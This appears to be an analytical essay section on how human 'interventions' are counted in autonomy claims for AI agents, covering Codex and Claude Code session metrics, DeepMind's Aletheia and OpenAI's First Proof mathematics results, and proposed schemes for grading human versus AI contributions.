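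Whether approvals count as interventions could by itself determine the measured reliability. In the snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, 7.2% would have interrupted the user in manual mode, but only 0.03% did with Auto-review. If actions are independent, the chance of at least one interruption in a 100-action task is over 99.9% in manual mode and about 3% with Auto-review. If OpenAI did count approvals, its figure would mostly reflect how many researchers had Auto-review on.

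The figure also covers only successes. The share of all tasks that agents completed unaided is

s × (1 − h)

where s is the success rate and h is the share of successes with an intervention. If agents succeeded at 60% of these tasks, and 55% of the successes involved an intervention, they completed 27% unaided. Because h is above one half, the unaided share must be less than half of the success rate, whatever that was.

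Fortune (2026) changed the finding in two ways. It wrote that the tasks "took agents" four to eight hours, but those hours were an estimate of human effort, not the agent's running time. An agent might finish a six-hour human task in 30 minutes, and one intervention in 30 minutes is 12 times as frequent as one in six hours. Fortune also wrote that the tasks "required" an intervention, where OpenAI had written "involved". "Required" implies that the interventions were necessary, whereas OpenAI counted all interventions, although its remark about steering gives some support to Fortune's wording.

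### Anthropic's fall from 5.4 to 3.3

Anthropic reported that interventions per session among its staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. In a footnote, it explains that Claude sorted the sessions into four levels of complexity and judged whether each succeeded, but it doesn't explain there what counted as an intervention.

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that, across 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts, the average number of human turns (messages from the user) fell from 6.2 per transcript in February 2025 to 4.1 in August. If the August figure includes the opening instruction, staff sent about 3.1 follow-up messages per transcript that month. The 5.4 interventions reported for the same month must then include something else, such as approvals or interruptions, unless the two analyses used different samples.

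Anthropic's later study of about 400,000 sessions provides a check on the December figure. A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took around ten actions per turn. The sessions came from users in general, who may work differently from Anthropic's staff, but they show roughly what each rule would produce.

| What counts | Interventions in a typical session |
|---|---|
| Approvals, if every action needs one | 40 |
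| Messages after the opening instruction | 3 |
| Interruptions, in 5% to 9% of turns | 0.2 to 0.4 |

The figure of 3.3 is closest to a count of follow-up messages, but such a count doesn't fit the August figure of 5.4.

The meaning of the fall from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session between August and December depends on whether approvals count. If they do, the agent may not have changed at all. Sessions might have had, on average, three messages and 2.4 approvals in August, then three messages and 0.3 approvals in December because more people had switched on auto-approve. If only corrections count, staff had to correct Claude 39% less often per session, which would be a real improvement as long as they were checking its work as carefully as before.

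A count of follow-up messages per session has its own weakness, because it depends on how much work people put into a session, which isn't the same as a run. Suppose a developer does three tasks per session and sends an average of 5.4 follow-up messages, of which two start new tasks and 3.4 concern work already under way. If the developer opened a new session for each task instead, the average would drop to 3.4/3, or about 1.1, even though nothing else had changed.

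The doubled success rate that Anthropic reported alongside the fall in interventions is weaker support than it seems, because it covers only the most complex of the four groups of tasks, while the average number of interventions appears to cover all sessions. Claude could have become much better at the hardest tasks while people intervened less in the easy ones for some other reason.

### What "without human intervention" can leave out

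Mathematics is a good field for examining claims that an AI system worked alone, because some people who make these claims also publish their prompts. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in February that its mathematics agent, Aletheia, had generated a research paper "without any human intervention". The paper calculates eigenweights, which are constants in a formula from arithmetic geometry.

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person asked Aletheia to calculate the eigenweights for one family of cases, and it gave a fully correct solution. The person then asked about a second family and a third, and Aletheia solved those too. A human author wrote the final paper, on the principle that only people can be accountable for a paper's contents.

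The claim holds for the three runs, since each started with a question and ended with a correct answer without anyone stepping in. It doesn't hold for the finished paper. If we treat the whole project as one run and count every message after the first, as *SWE-WhatIf* does, there were two interventions.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) goes further and credits Aletheia with the entire research process, starting with understanding the problem. But the problem came from earlier work by three mathematicians who had calculated some eigenweights and didn't know how to find the rest. They gave it to Aletheia because an earlier model had solved a special case with a proof they preferred to their own.

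A second case shows more of the work that a short description can hide. First Proof is a challenge in which mathematicians published ten research problems that they had solved themselves but whose solutions weren't yet online. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that the company ran an internal model on all ten "with limited human supervision", and that at least five of its proofs are probably correct. Between them, the OpenAI and DeepMind accounts show at least six kinds of human work that a claim of autonomy can leave out:

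- *Choosing the question.* Three of DeepMind's papers, including the one on eigenweights, grew out of unplanned successes in a wider test. Aletheia made no progress by itself on most of the other problems.
- *Hints in the prompt.* OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts.
- *Restarts.* OpenAI tried successive versions of the model while it was still in training. It solved two of the problems at first and at least three more later.
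- *Choosing the best of several runs.* For some problems, OpenAI's staff picked the best of a few attempts.
- *Checking the result.* OpenAI relied on feedback from experts to judge which proofs were probably correct. It had also believed in a sixth proof, until First Proof's official commentary and further analysis by the community convinced it that the proof was wrong.
- *Getting the proof into shape.* After expert feedback, OpenAI asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. It also passed material back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style.

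According to The Sociable, First Proof's rules didn't allow any human input on the mathematics, so the expert feedback drew scrutiny. OpenAI acknowledged that its process wasn't as clean as a controlled evaluation should be. The prompts in its published appendix are patterns and examples meant to simulate what its staff did, so outsiders can't count the interventions from them.

Restarts and hints are a particular problem for any count because an opening instruction isn't an intervention. Suppose Agent B's supervisor stops sending corrections, waits for each faulty run to end, and starts a new one with the correction in the opening instruction. The 40 corrections are no longer counted, and the number of runs rises to 140. Under the third rule, B's rate falls from 0.65 to 25/140, or 0.18, which is better than A's 0.30. Grouping the attempts by task and counting each such restart as a correction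 brings B back to 0.65.

Choosing between runs can also raise a score. DeepMind ran Aletheia twice on the First Proof problems, using a different base model each time and pasting in the problems unchanged. The first run solved four problems and the second solved five, but DeepMind's headline result is six because it took the better answer to each problem. (Five of seven experts called one of the six correct.) Aletheia's combined result beat OpenAI's five, but its better single run only matched it. The comparison still favors OpenAI, because its staff had guided the model.

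Aletheia offered solutions to the same six problems in both runs and none to the other four. A user with both sets would need to know which solutions to keep, because two of the six proofs from the first run were wrong and only the expert graders knew which ones.

Checking took far more work in DeepMind's test of 700 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Aletheia, using a model from November 2025, returned 212 possible solutions. Mathematicians sifted them, and specialists then examined the most promising ones. Of the 200 they could definitely mark right or wrong, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 50 were correct only for a reading of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended. The other 13 solved the intended problem, but only four of them seem to be the first solution to all or part of it. People therefore had 53 candidates to check for every new result.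 Feng and colleagues still class the results as essentially autonomous, because people corrected only minor inaccuracies in the solutions.

In a later round of First Proof, the researchers ran every query themselves instead of leaving it to the AI companies, according to Harvard FAS. This meant a company could no longer add a hint or quietly try again. The researchers tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic systems built for mathematics, and people still refereed the proofs.

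### Levels and cards for human help in mathematics

Mathematicians increasingly need a standard way to report human help. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede describe a heated dispute over how much people and AI each contributed to OpenAI's September 2026 proof of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. Feng and colleagues point out that mathematicians, as well as AI companies, can have a reason to overstate the AI's share, because it brings publicity.

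Their own proposal, modelled on the levels for self-driving cars, gives each result a letter and a number. The letter shows who produced the core mathematics:

- H means that it is primarily human, with minor help from AI.
- C means that people and AI both contributed something essential.
- A means that AI produced it "without any essential human intervention".

The number measures the result's importance, from 0 for negligible novelty to 4 for a landmark breakthrough. Level 2 covers anything publishable in a respectable journal. Feng and colleagues also propose a "human-AI interaction card", which lists in order what the people and the AI each did and links to the original prompts and outputs. They published cards for three of their papers.

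| Subject | What people did | What the AI did | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenweights | Asked about three families of cases, one after another | Solved all three | A2 |
| Independent sets (points in a network with no direct links between them) | Asked two questions, then worked out the second proof in detail | Solved the first and outlined a proof of the second | C2 |
| A generalisation of an Erdős problem | Posed the original problem, proved a broader version and asked for another, then extended that and proved it | Solved the original and suggested a further generalisation | C2 |

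Each card has three human entries. By a plain count of human acts, the three projects would therefore be equally autonomous, although in one the people only asked questions and in the other two they proved theorems. A reader can apply almost any counting rule to the cards, but not to the letter alone. However, the cards cover only successful projects, starting from the first query, so they leave out the problems on which Aletheia made no progress.

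The letter grade also doesn't measure reliability. All four of the new Erdős results get an A, although only 13 of the 200 solutions that mathematicians could judge were meaningfully correct. Aletheia came up with the ideas in the successful cases, but nobody could have used its output without checking it.

The eigenweights paper has DeepMind's highest rating for autonomy, but it would get a quite different rating under other 2026 schemes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) ranks systems from Level 0 to Level 5 by how much people intervene in the scientific process. A system at Level 1 performs one bounded task, and a system at Level 2 combines several. A system identifies important problems by itself only at Level 5. Aletheia answered questions that people had chosen, so this work belongs at Level 1 or 2.

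*The Agentic Researcher* (2026) defines five levels, from no AI to fully autonomous research loops. At Level 3 ("Collaborator"), a person reviews each output and assigns the next task. The eigenweights work was close to this, because a person posed the second question after a correct answer to the first. The three schemes give different results because DeepMind's is based on who produced the mathematics, while the other two also depend on who decided what to work on.

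*From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026) recommends disclosing the AI's part in each of four stages instead of assigning a single level: formulating the problem, finding a solution, verifying it and explaining it. For the eigenweights paper, people formulated the problem and Aletheia found the solution. Aletheia also has a built-in verifier, but a human author is accountable for the result and wrote the explanation. This disclosure is a sentence longer than the label "A2", but it makes it much harder to mistake autonomy in one stage for autonomy in all of them.

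The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is harder to classify. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge found it working with Claude, and that independent mathematicians then used several proof-checking programs to confirm its 17 million lines. McBurnett (2026) quotes Alpöge in *After the heroes* as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof's importance is clearly Level 4, since Feng and colleagues give the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of that level.

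The letter is less clear. The remark suggests that Alpöge contributed a good deal before the end, which would make the proof a C4, or an A4 if none of that contribution was essential. "Essential" here means much the same as "necessary" does for other interventions, so a complete record of the exchanges could show what Alpöge contributed but not whether Claude would have found the proof without it.
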